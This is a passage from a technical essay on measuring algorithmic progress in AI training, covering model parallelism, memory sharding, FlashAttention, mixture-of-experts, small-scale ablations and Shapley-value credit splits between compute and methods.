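Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this for transformers with few exchanges between chips. Suppose a layer's small network uses one matrix to expand 1,000 numbers to 4,000, applies a non-linear step, and uses a second matrix to reduce them to 1,000 again. With two chips, each calculates 2,000 of the 4,000 numbers, applies the non-linear step to them, and multiplies them by its half of the second matrix to get 1,000 partial sums. The chips then add their partial sums together.

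If each chip took half of the 1,000 inputs instead, it would have only partial sums of all 4,000 numbers. The chips would have to add these together before the non-linear step, because applying that step to each part separately gives a different answer. Attention is easier to split, since each chip can handle some of the heads.

Each layer then needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In GPT-3, each exchange covers about 50 megabytes per passage of text, so the 384 exchanges across its 96 layers cover about 19 gigabytes. Tensor parallelism therefore works best inside one server, where the links between chips are fast. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit of tensor parallelism at about 20 billion parameters on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. When Rajbhandari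 and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two older servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. Google's LSTM translation system had already placed different layers on different GPUs in 2016. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, built a library that does this for any network made of successive layers. If a whole batch moves through the chips at once, only one chip works at a time. GPipe cuts the batch into micro-batches, so the first chip can start on the second micro-batch while the second chip works on the first. With K chips and M micro-batches, each chip is idle for about

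(K − 1)/(M + K − 1)

of the time. Eight chips are idle 88% of the time with one micro-batch and 18% with 32. In tests on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, going from 1 micro-batch to 32 made eight chips train a transformer 4.8 times as fast. The chips update the parameters only after the last micro-batch, so the update is the same as on a single chip.

A pipeline only has to send the numbers at the boundary between two groups of layers, about 50 megabytes per passage in each direction for GPT-3, so it can run over slower links. On GPUs without fast connections, Huang and colleagues got a 3.3-fold speed-up from four times as many chips.

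Memory sharding, the method in *ZeRO*, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate copies. Each chip stores and updates only its own share of the optimiser's records, then sends the new parameter values to the others. Gradients can be sharded too, because a chip needs the pooled gradient only for the parameters it updates. When the parameters are also sharded, the chip that holds a layer's parameters sends them to the others just before they are needed. The others discard them after use, so the chip has to send them again for the backward pass. The table gives the results for a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, excluding activations.

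| What the 64 chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip | Data moved per update, relative to data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | 1 |
| Optimiser's records | 31.4 GB | 1 |
| Records and gradients | 16.6 GB | 1 |
| Records, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB | 1.5 |

Narayanan and colleagues combined the methods, using tensor parallelism within each server, pipelines between servers and data parallelism across the whole cluster. They ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of peak speed, and estimated that a full run would take about three months. The next table separates the models that each paper reports training from those that were only shown to fit in memory or run just long enough to time.

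| Method | What the chips exchange | Trained | Fitted or timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per layer | 8.3 billion parameters | about 20 billion |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and gradients at the boundaries | 6 billion | 84 billion |
| Memory sharding | Gradients and parameters | 17 billion | 170 billion, with tensor parallelism |
| All three forms of parallelism together | Partial results, boundary activations and gradients | – | 1 trillion |

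Developers still use these methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues pretraining innovations, lists GPipe, tensor parallelism, ZeRO and the combined scheme among the techniques behind Llama 3, and ZeRO among those behind DeepSeek-V3.

Mixture-of-experts models need memory sharding and model parallelism even more, because the parameters that a token skips still take up memory. Training Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters with Adam would take 16.6 terabytes of memory, or 208 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Sanderson and colleagues note that the success of these models depended on ways to run many experts in parallel across chips. So some of the savings that researchers credit to mixture-of-experts models also depend on systems work.

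### What a one-chip limit would have cost

Developers limited to models that fit on one chip could still have used more compute by training those models on more text. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, with constants A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, gives a rough estimate of how much this would have improved the models.

Suppose a developer spends Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. That is enough to train on about 70 trillion tokens, 50 times Chinchilla's training text. The formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.37, which a model of the best size would reach with about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the size limit wastes about 94% of the compute. Even with unlimited text and compute, the small model's reducible loss would stay above 0.32, which a model of the best size would reach with about 10²³ FLOP.

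These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the runs it is based on, and the limit rises as chips get more memory. The pattern still matches what the removal test predicts for an enabling contribution. Without model parallelism or sharding, developers lose nothing on models that fit on one chip. Above that size, they need extra compute by a factor that grows with model size, and eventually they cannot match the result at all.

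The test gives a different answer when applied to one method at a time, because the other methods can partly replace it. Narayanan and colleagues found their combination 70% faster than full sharding for models with 175 billion and 530 billion parameters. They were comparing their own software with a competitor's, but even if the figure is right, a developer without their combination could still have trained the model, only more slowly. Developers can also move some of the data to the host computer's ordinary memory, though Rajbhandari and colleagues cite a case in which such transfers took up to half of the training time. The methods as a group make it possible to train these models, but once one of them works, adding another mostly increases throughput.

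### Using 100,000 chips

Splitting the model also helps when memory is not the constraint. Narayanan and colleagues point out that data parallelism can use at most one chip per passage of text in the batch. Chinchilla's later batches of 3 million tokens hold about 1,460 passages of 2,048 tokens, so data parallelism alone could use at most about 1,460 chips. A developer with 100,000 chips could use larger batches, with diminishing returns, or spread each copy of the model over at least 68 chips. Model parallelism therefore lets developers use more chips than the critical batch size would otherwise allow.

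Model parallelism can leave chips idle. Splitting a layer among more chips means each one does less arithmetic and waits more between exchanges, and longer pipelines need more micro-batches to keep their chips busy. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed, even with fast links.

### Training across sites

A developer without enough power or space for all its chips in one place may want to train one model at several sites, but the obstacle is the network connection between them. In the trillion-parameter test, pooling the gradients used 13 terabytes per second of network capacity, and Narayanan and colleagues warned that slower connections would limit scaling.

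Chinchilla's gradients fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Two sites would need about 11 seconds per update to pool them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. A 90-day run with 470,000 updates allows 16.5 seconds for each, so pooling would take up about two-thirds of the time unless the chips could keep calculating during the transfer. If the sites pooled their changes once every 100 updates, pooling would add an average of about 0.1 seconds per update.

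In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates before the sites combine their changes. Unlike tensor or pipeline parallelism, this does not give the same result as training in one place, because the copies diverge between exchanges. A developer may therefore need more compute to reach the same loss. Such a method could raise the usable-compute ceiling for a developer with several small sites and still have a compute-equivalent gain below 1.

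Barnett's catalogue does not cover DiLoCo or INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model trained with related methods. He suggests studying how much compute it takes to develop such methods, since progress on them could make rules that limit large training runs harder to enforce.

### Spending FLOP to save memory

Activation recomputation also lowers FLOP efficiency to make a larger run possible. The chips discard most of the activations during the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen et al., 2016) showed that the memory can grow only with the square root of the number of layers if the chips do one extra forward pass. For example, the chips can divide 1,000 layers into about 32 groups of 32 and keep only the output of each group. In the backward pass they rebuild one group at a time, so they never hold more than about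 64 layers' activations. In the paper, recomputation cut the memory for a 1,000-layer residual network from 48 gigabytes to 7.

Under the 6 × N × D rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two of them in the forward pass. A second forward pass raises the total to eight, so the run needs a third more arithmetic to reach the same loss, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of 0.75. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more training time in their runs.

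Whether a FLOP count includes the repeated arithmetic depends on the counting method. Estimates based on how long the chips ran include it, as do direct counts of every operation. The 6 × N × D rule leaves it out, so the run appears to use the same compute as one that stored everything, but to take longer. Two published figures for the same run can differ by a third for this reason alone.

Korthikanti and colleagues then eliminated most of the recalculation. In the formula for activation memory, the term 5 × a × s/h comes from the attention weights, and for GPT-3 it makes up 80 of the 114 units. These weights take a lot of memory but little arithmetic to rebuild, so the chips recalculate only them and store the rest. The researchers also split some activations that tensor parallelism had duplicated on every chip. With GPT-3 split over eight chips, the formula gives 23 units per chip with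 tensor parallelism alone and 4.25 with both changes, which fits the fivefold reduction they report.

On a model with 530 billion parameters and 2,240 GPUs, their method cut the extra time from recomputation by more than 90%. The share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic rose from 42.1% to 54.2%, which made training 29% faster. This is an efficiency gain over the earlier system, but both systems are less efficient than one whose chips had unlimited memory would be.

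### FlashAttention and the cost of moving data

FlashAttention speeds up a run without changing its arithmetic. A GPU has a small, very fast memory on the chip and a much larger, slower one beside it. Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole table of scores to the slow memory, and reads it back for the next step. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, each head has a table of 4.2 million scores. FlashAttention loads one block of keys and values at a time into the fast memory, does all the attention steps for that block there, and adds the result to the output, so it never has to write the full table to the slow memory.

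The result is exact. The number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, but memory use grows only in proportion to it. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a speed-up of two to three times over the standard software for attention.

*FlashAttention* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, argues that many earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated the scores to save FLOP but may not have saved time, because they tended to ignore the time spent accessing memory. An approximation that halves the operations can have a compute-equivalent gain of 2 and still take as long to run.

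Saving memory can also let developers train on longer passages. Sanderson and colleagues report that FlashAttention made passages about four times as long practical, including texts that would previously have overflowed the chips' memory.

### What should the count include?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP efficiency leaves out FlashAttention, as well as pipeline and tensor parallelism, which make large-scale training more feasible. They suggest judging algorithmic progress on several scales, including stability, capability and the cost of using a model. Their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023 therefore excludes the contribution of the systems that made large training runs possible, although it depends on gains calculated at the amounts of compute those systems made usable.

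Sanderson and colleagues give FlashAttention a formal gain of 1 and separately report a speed-up of two to four times as the measure of its practical value. In their own small experiments, too, it saved time but hardly reduced the number of training steps.

Barnett defines algorithmic progress more broadly, to include lower loss, better use of hardware and the ability to handle longer texts. Of his 36 innovations, 13 do mathematically the same work in a different way, either by splitting training across chips or by running it with less time or memory. A list of only the innovations that lower the loss for a given FLOP count would leave out these 13, more than a third of his catalogue.

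Nine innovations used negligible FLOP in development. Eight are systems techniques and the ninth is a tokenizer. The systems techniques leave the mathematical result unchanged, so the researchers only had to run a few training steps to check that the software worked and measure its speed, though they needed many chips to do so. Barnett estimates that the hardware used for Narayanan and colleagues' combined scheme could perform about 480,000 trillion operations per second, the highest figure in his catalogue and over 5,000 times that of the machine used for the first transformer.

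A further option is to count chip time instead of FLOP. The two are related by

chip time = FLOP needed / (peak speed × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. A better architecture reduces the FLOP, a better chip raises the peak speed, and systems work mostly raises utilisation. An informal estimate from early 2024 applied this split to GPT-3. It concluded that a developer could by then match the model with about 170 times fewer FLOP and 414 times less chip time, after adjusting for faster chips. The extra factor of about 2.4 came from using the hardware better, since GPT-3's GPUs had run at only about a fifth of their peak speed. Both totals multiply several guesses and have wide margins of error.

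Measuring progress in chip time counts the gains from FlashAttention and faster pipelines, but these gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54.2%, so better software could make the same chips at most 1.85 times as fast. Chip time also misses the contribution of making a run possible. To measure how much chip time model parallelism saved on GPT-3, a researcher would need the chip time of the same run without it, and that run was impossible on the chips of 2020.

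## Why do small experiments miss what some innovations do?

Few researchers can afford to repeat a large training run with one component removed, so most estimates of what an innovation contributes come from small models that train for hours or days on a few chips. These experiments measure how much compute the innovation saves at that size, but they cannot show whether the saving grows in larger runs or whether a larger run would fail without it.

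### Six years of recipes and data

The September 2026 essay that compared model research to building a container ship came with an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the two researchers chose one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo 2, and differ in their optimisers, normalization, activation functions, starting parameters and other details. The text ranges from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered scrape of the web.

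The researchers trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. Losses on different collections of text can't be compared, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and worked out how much more compute the older recipe or older text needed to reach the same score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

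The researchers warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Their largest compute budget was about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a run of that size trains a model of about 290 million parameters for about 22,000 updates. The spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run became unavoidable only after 80,000 updates. The researchers say the benefits of some changes, including OLMo 2's layer normalization and query-key normalization, may appear only at larger scales or with longer texts. Their method also doesn't count reductions in the compute needed to run a finished model.

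The researchers' version of GPT-3 did show signs of instability, with gradient spikes when it trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources. A compute multiplier reflects instability only if the instability lowers the final score, so training smoothly doesn't by itself raise a recipe's multiplier.

The experiment may also overstate the value of data for large models. The researchers suggest that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it can absorb so little, while a large one can also use worse text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, similarly claims that filtering helps at small amounts of compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

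### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured individual changes to the transformer in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time, retuned the learning rate each time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, an activation function with a learned gate, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
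| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| Normalization before the block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is below 2, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule gives a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four together lost a factor of 1.33 based on lines fitted to models of many sizes, or 2.7 based on the curves of individual training runs. The combined gain was also smaller than predicted for the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the fitted lines gave 7.9 and the individual curves 5.9.

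An ablation like this can detect a multiplier that already works in a tiny model, but not a remedy for a problem that the tiny model doesn't have. The settings imply a network about four layers deep, and removing residual connections made little difference even in the 18-layer image network that He and colleagues tested in 2015. The passages were 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on length. They also say that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more stable and reliable, but the gains of 1.09 for RMSNorm and under 1.05 for the schedules don't reflect this.

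They did check whether the four changes mattered more at larger sizes, and they treat the gap between the two scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, as almost no difference. If the gap is real, it would multiply the modern recipe's advantage by about 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, or 2.2 over eight such increases. They infer that no single component changes the exponent much, but a growing gain from one component could have hidden a shrinking gain from another.

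### Advances that depend on compute

Sanderson and colleagues tested their two classes of innovation, compute-independent and compute-dependent, by training small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 updates, though they estimate that the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of updates the baseline took to reach a given loss by the number the new method took.

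| Method | Their class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

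The paper concluded that its results support the distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent methods. The compute-independent methods helped at both sizes, while the two compute-dependent ones hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. However, the combined gain, the paper's best-known number at about 3.5, fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, although compute-independent gains should be similar at both sizes. The compute-dependent methods also never produced a net gain.

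The larger model's figures for sparse attention also conflict with the paper's formula. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and the baseline 3.54. A method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of updates must have a gain of at least 1, but the paper gives 0.96. The upward trend for sparse attention may therefore be stronger than the table suggests, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

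Sanderson and colleagues did not test the most important cases, transformers against LSTMs and mixture-of-experts models against ordinary ones. They classified both from published results. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay about the same research, Josephson (2025) nevertheless argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He describes the test model as having 165 million parameters, which matches neither size in the paper.

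A critic replied that a gain can grow with compute and still be discoverable in small experiments. According to the critic, the papers that introduced the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all relied on runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, around seven orders of magnitude less than the largest runs of 2025. The first experiments were probably even smaller. If a gain grows in a regular way, researchers can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate.

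The critic also objected that the tests provided little evidence about the two classes of innovation. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method whose test results the critic could find, and the experiment did not measure its intended benefit, which is to make a trained model more efficient to run. The critic added that the transformer already helps a great deal at very small scale.

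The 2017 translation results support that last point, though small speech models are an exception. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers also supports the critic's point about method, because it found a growing gap between the two using only small models of many sizes.

Josephson had already answered a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers might extrapolate from smaller runs. He replied that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers can get. He may well be right that most researchers lack the compute for such experiments, but that does not show that the gains are invisible at smaller scales. The critic accepted that today's unpublished techniques may be harder to predict from small runs than the famous ones were.

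### Mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding arithmetic per token (*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, 2026). This can save a factor of 2 or 20 in compute, depending largely on how researchers set up the comparison.

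Routing is difficult to get right at small scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate of a gain of at most 2 from earlier comparisons. Some of those comparisons found gains well below 2, and one that found a larger gain had not matched the compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found much larger savings in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran over 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, varying the size of the experts. They estimated that, with the best expert size for each compute budget, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an ordinary (dense) transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

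An earlier study by Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage above a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues attributed this apparent limit to two choices in the experiment's setup. Clark's group trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger ones, and they made each expert as large as the network it replaced.

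The estimate of 20 to 40 is also uncertain. Because each token uses only a small part of the model, even the largest of these runs probably used less than 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 100,000. The fitted irreducible loss is also only 0.47, far below the 1.68 to 2.01 in other studies, and this value strongly affects the curves at high compute.

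In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the gain from using a mixture of experts rises as a power of compute, and is larger when each token uses a smaller share of the experts. Their fitted law predicted a gain of over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. To check this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model ended with a slightly lower loss, although the dense model did about 7.2 times as much arithmetic.

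This is the best-supported of the estimates, because the researchers made a prediction and then tested it at larger scale. The estimate is inexact because both models trained on far more text per parameter than they would need to reach the same loss with the least compute. There is also some theoretical doubt that the gain grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and not its exponents, in which case the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

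On this evidence, mixture-of-experts makes compute go further, by a factor that probably grows with the amount of compute. If the factor is 7, a dense model would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match Kimi K2, which used roughly 3 × 10²⁴. If it is 40, the dense model would need about 10²⁶. The architecture would count as enabling only for a developer who could not complete a dense run of that size.

### Multi-query attention

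Multi-query attention hardly changes the loss, and its main benefit comes after training. When a model writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recalculate them. Normally each attention head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads in a layer share one set, which divides the memory needed to store them by the number of heads.

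For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the stored keys and values for a text of 2,048 tokens take 9.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. For 128,000 tokens they take about 600 gigabytes, which would require eight 80-gigabyte chips. Sharing one set of keys and values across GPT-3's 96 heads would cut the 600 gigabytes to about 6.

Noam Shazeer introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it on translation. According to Sanderson and colleagues, it scored 28.5 BLEU against 28.4 for standard attention, with slightly worse perplexity. Training took almost the same time per token, 13.0 microseconds against 13.2, but the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The gains of 0.67 and 0.93 in the small GPT-2-style models suggest that an experimenter who measured only the loss would reject the method and miss the faster generation, which is the reason to adopt it.

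Sanderson and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent because memory matters more as models and texts grow. But the critic pointed out that researchers can calculate the memory saving from the number of heads, without a large run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal forum post from February 2026, lists multi-query attention among the innovations that make long texts practical. Its author, who claims no expertise in training language models, says that without them, the memory needed for long texts would leave the chips' arithmetic capacity almost unused. Later designs, such as grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values within small groups of heads, recovered most of the quality lost with multi-query attention.

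Multi-query attention makes training slightly less efficient, but it helps make models usable on long texts by raising the maximum length a developer can afford to serve. That benefit does not appear on a curve of loss against training compute.

### How to tell the kinds apart

When researchers repeat the removal test at several scales, they have to tune both versions of the recipe at each scale, because the best settings change with compute. As compute rose a thousandfold in experiments by Tian and colleagues, the best learning rate fell to about a third of its starting value and the best batch size grew about twelvefold. A recipe tuned only at the smallest scale would look worse and worse as compute increased, and researchers could mistake this for a limit on how far the recipe can scale.

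They also need to count failed runs, which a scaling law fitted only to the best runs leaves out. If half the runs fail near the end, a finished model takes about twice as much compute as the curve predicts. The table shows invented results for two innovations. Each gain compares the old recipe with the new one, and the failures are from the old recipe.

| Compute (FLOP) | Innovation A: gain | A: failed runs | Innovation B: gain | B: failed runs |
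|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.2 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.7 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 3 of 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.1 | 0 of 10 | undefined | 10 of 10 |

Innovation A is a scale-dependent multiplier, because the old recipe still works at every scale but needs a growing multiple of the compute to match it. Innovation B is an enabling contribution, because it makes no difference until the old recipe starts to fail. In experiments run only at 10¹⁸ FLOP, A looks like an ordinary multiplier and B looks useless.

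Ten runs per cell would still be a small sample. Even 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Before researchers conclude that the old recipe has reached a ceiling, they also need to try to rescue it, for example with a lower learning rate.

Experiments should measure training time and memory as well as loss. In the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, FlashAttention had a gain of exactly 1.00 but cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts kept lowering the loss, but when they took training time into account, splitting each expert into 8 beat splitting it into 16, because routing took too long. Memory per chip matters most when the old recipe nearly fills the chip, since the next larger model trained with that recipe may not run at all.

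A test can miss effects that appear only above the largest scale it covers. Marin's model trained for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP before its spikes became unavoidable, 5,000 times the largest budget in the table. Wortsman and colleagues provoked some failures in small models by raising the learning rate, but this method works only for failures that a high learning rate can trigger.

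## How should credit be divided between compute and the innovations that made it usable?

Researchers usually measure AI progress by multiplying how many times more compute developers use by how many times less compute new methods need for the same result. If the new methods are efficiency multipliers, the two numbers measure the separate contributions of compute and methods. If they are enabling contributions, the extra compute and the new methods would each have achieved little without the other. Dividing the credit then requires an assumption about how to share a joint result, and different assumptions give very different answers.

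### Effective compute

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest training runs by the 25-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet (44-fold by 2019). By this estimate, a developer still using the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times as much compute to reach the capabilities of 2018, along with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that".

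In its summary of the paper, OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. But an inflation adjustment needs a price for the same goods in both years, and some AI systems have no 2012 compute figure to compare because the methods of the time could not produce them. OpenAI also wrote there that the first breakthrough to achieve a capability may reduce the cost from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

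Hernandez and Brown therefore thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could measure. They guessed that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. As an example, they imagined scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They thought this could easily take 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo needed, though nobody has run the experiment.

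Ho and colleagues made the same calculation for language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 58% of that growth. They warned that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

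### Epoch AI's split between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, also divided credit for the improvement in the models' predictions among the number of parameters, the amount of text, and how efficiently each year's models used parameters and text. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each factor with the average improvement it makes when added.

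In Epoch AI's summary, more compute and data brought 60–95% of the gains, and better algorithms 5–40%. The table gives some of the comparisons.

| From | To | Share from more parameters and text | Share from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
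| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share of the credit fell because spending on compute grew faster than methods improved. They found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2017. They also report that Erdil and Besiroglu used the same method on image recognition and credited algorithms with 25–70% of the gains.

To work out these shares, the researchers need the loss of models that never existed, such as one with GPT-3's parameters and text but the methods of 2016. They estimate it with a fitted formula in which the loss changes smoothly with parameters, text and year. The main version of the formula has no term for the architecture and no limit on how far the methods of 2016 can scale. As a result, scaling gets 79% of the credit in the third row of the table, which covers the step from an LSTM to a transformer, whether or not anyone could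 have scaled an LSTM that far.

### Sharing a 100-fold gain

In the earlier example, an innovation raises a method's ceiling from 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²⁰. A developer at the old ceiling gains nothing from only adopting the innovation or only using 100 times as much compute, but doing both increases effective compute 100-fold. If each change is credited with the gain it brings when it is made, whichever comes second gets all the credit.

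| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 1× | 100× |
| Innovation first | 100× | 1× |
| Shapley value | 10× | 10× |

The Shapley value for each is √(1 × 100), or 10, the average of its credit in the two orders on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, a 3× multiplier gets credit for a factor of 3 in either order, and a 100-fold increase in compute for a factor of 100.

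The equal split assumes that adding compute first and adding the innovation first matter equally. In practice the innovation often came first, and assigning credit in that order would give it none. But removing the innovation from a modern run makes the result collapse, so it seems to deserve all the credit. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that choosing a difficult performance target also shifts nearly all the credit to algorithms.

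The split also depends on the scale used to measure effective compute. For a 3× multiplier and a 100-fold increase in compute, a logarithmic scale gives the multiplier 19% of the credit. Averaging the increases in effective compute without taking logarithms gives it 34%. Ho and colleagues did not use logarithms for the shares in their table.

It matters, too, how finely researchers divide the contributors. The table shows the Shapley values when compute rises 100-fold past the old ceiling.

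| What raises the ceiling | Credit to compute | Credit to each innovation |
|---|---|---|
| One innovation | 10× | 10× |
| Two innovations, both necessary | 4.6× | 4.6× |
| Two innovations, either one sufficient | 21.5× | 2.2× |

An innovation therefore loses credit when researchers find a substitute for it, as they did for batch normalization, even though its effect on past training runs has not changed. Splitting one innovation into two necessary parts also raises the combined credit for innovation from 10× to about 21.5×.

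*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a more realistic case. A company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting both the new chips and the engineers' 1.5-fold improvement overstates the total gain. The post's preferred approach is to credit the whole gain to compute, though it notes that this hides a lot of innovation.

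Suppose the company doubled its chips. The extra chips alone would have made training 1.33 times as fast, the engineers' work alone would have made no difference, and the two together doubled the speed. The Shapley values are about 1.63× for the chips and 1.22× for the engineering, which multiply to 2.

### Can interacting causes have separate shares?

Biologists and philosophers have discussed a similar problem, how to divide credit for a trait between genes and environment. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this is impossible when the two interact. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count each person's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick does not tell us who contributed more.

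Some causes do have separate shares. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) explains that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, each calculated without reference to the other, and the two forces have the same units and add together.

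Efficiency multipliers work much like these forces. On a logarithmic scale, a 3× multiplier adds the same amount at every level of compute below the ceiling, so its share of the credit does not depend on the order in which contributions are counted.

For an enabling contribution, no choice of measurement scale produces separate shares. In the example above, neither the innovation nor the compute changes the result alone, but together they improve it 100-fold. If their contributions added up on some scale, the two together would not change the result either. Lewontin's objection therefore applies in full to a sharp ceiling. It applies less to scale-dependent gains, for which the order in which the contributions are counted changes the shares but each share stays finite.

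Researchers can still ask how much worse a model would be without a particular innovation, or with a hundredth of the compute. These questions have definite answers, but the answers are not shares of the credit, because they need not add up to 100%. In the example, removing either the innovation or the extra compute loses the whole gain, so the two losses add up to 200% of it.

### What makes up the 22,000-fold gain?

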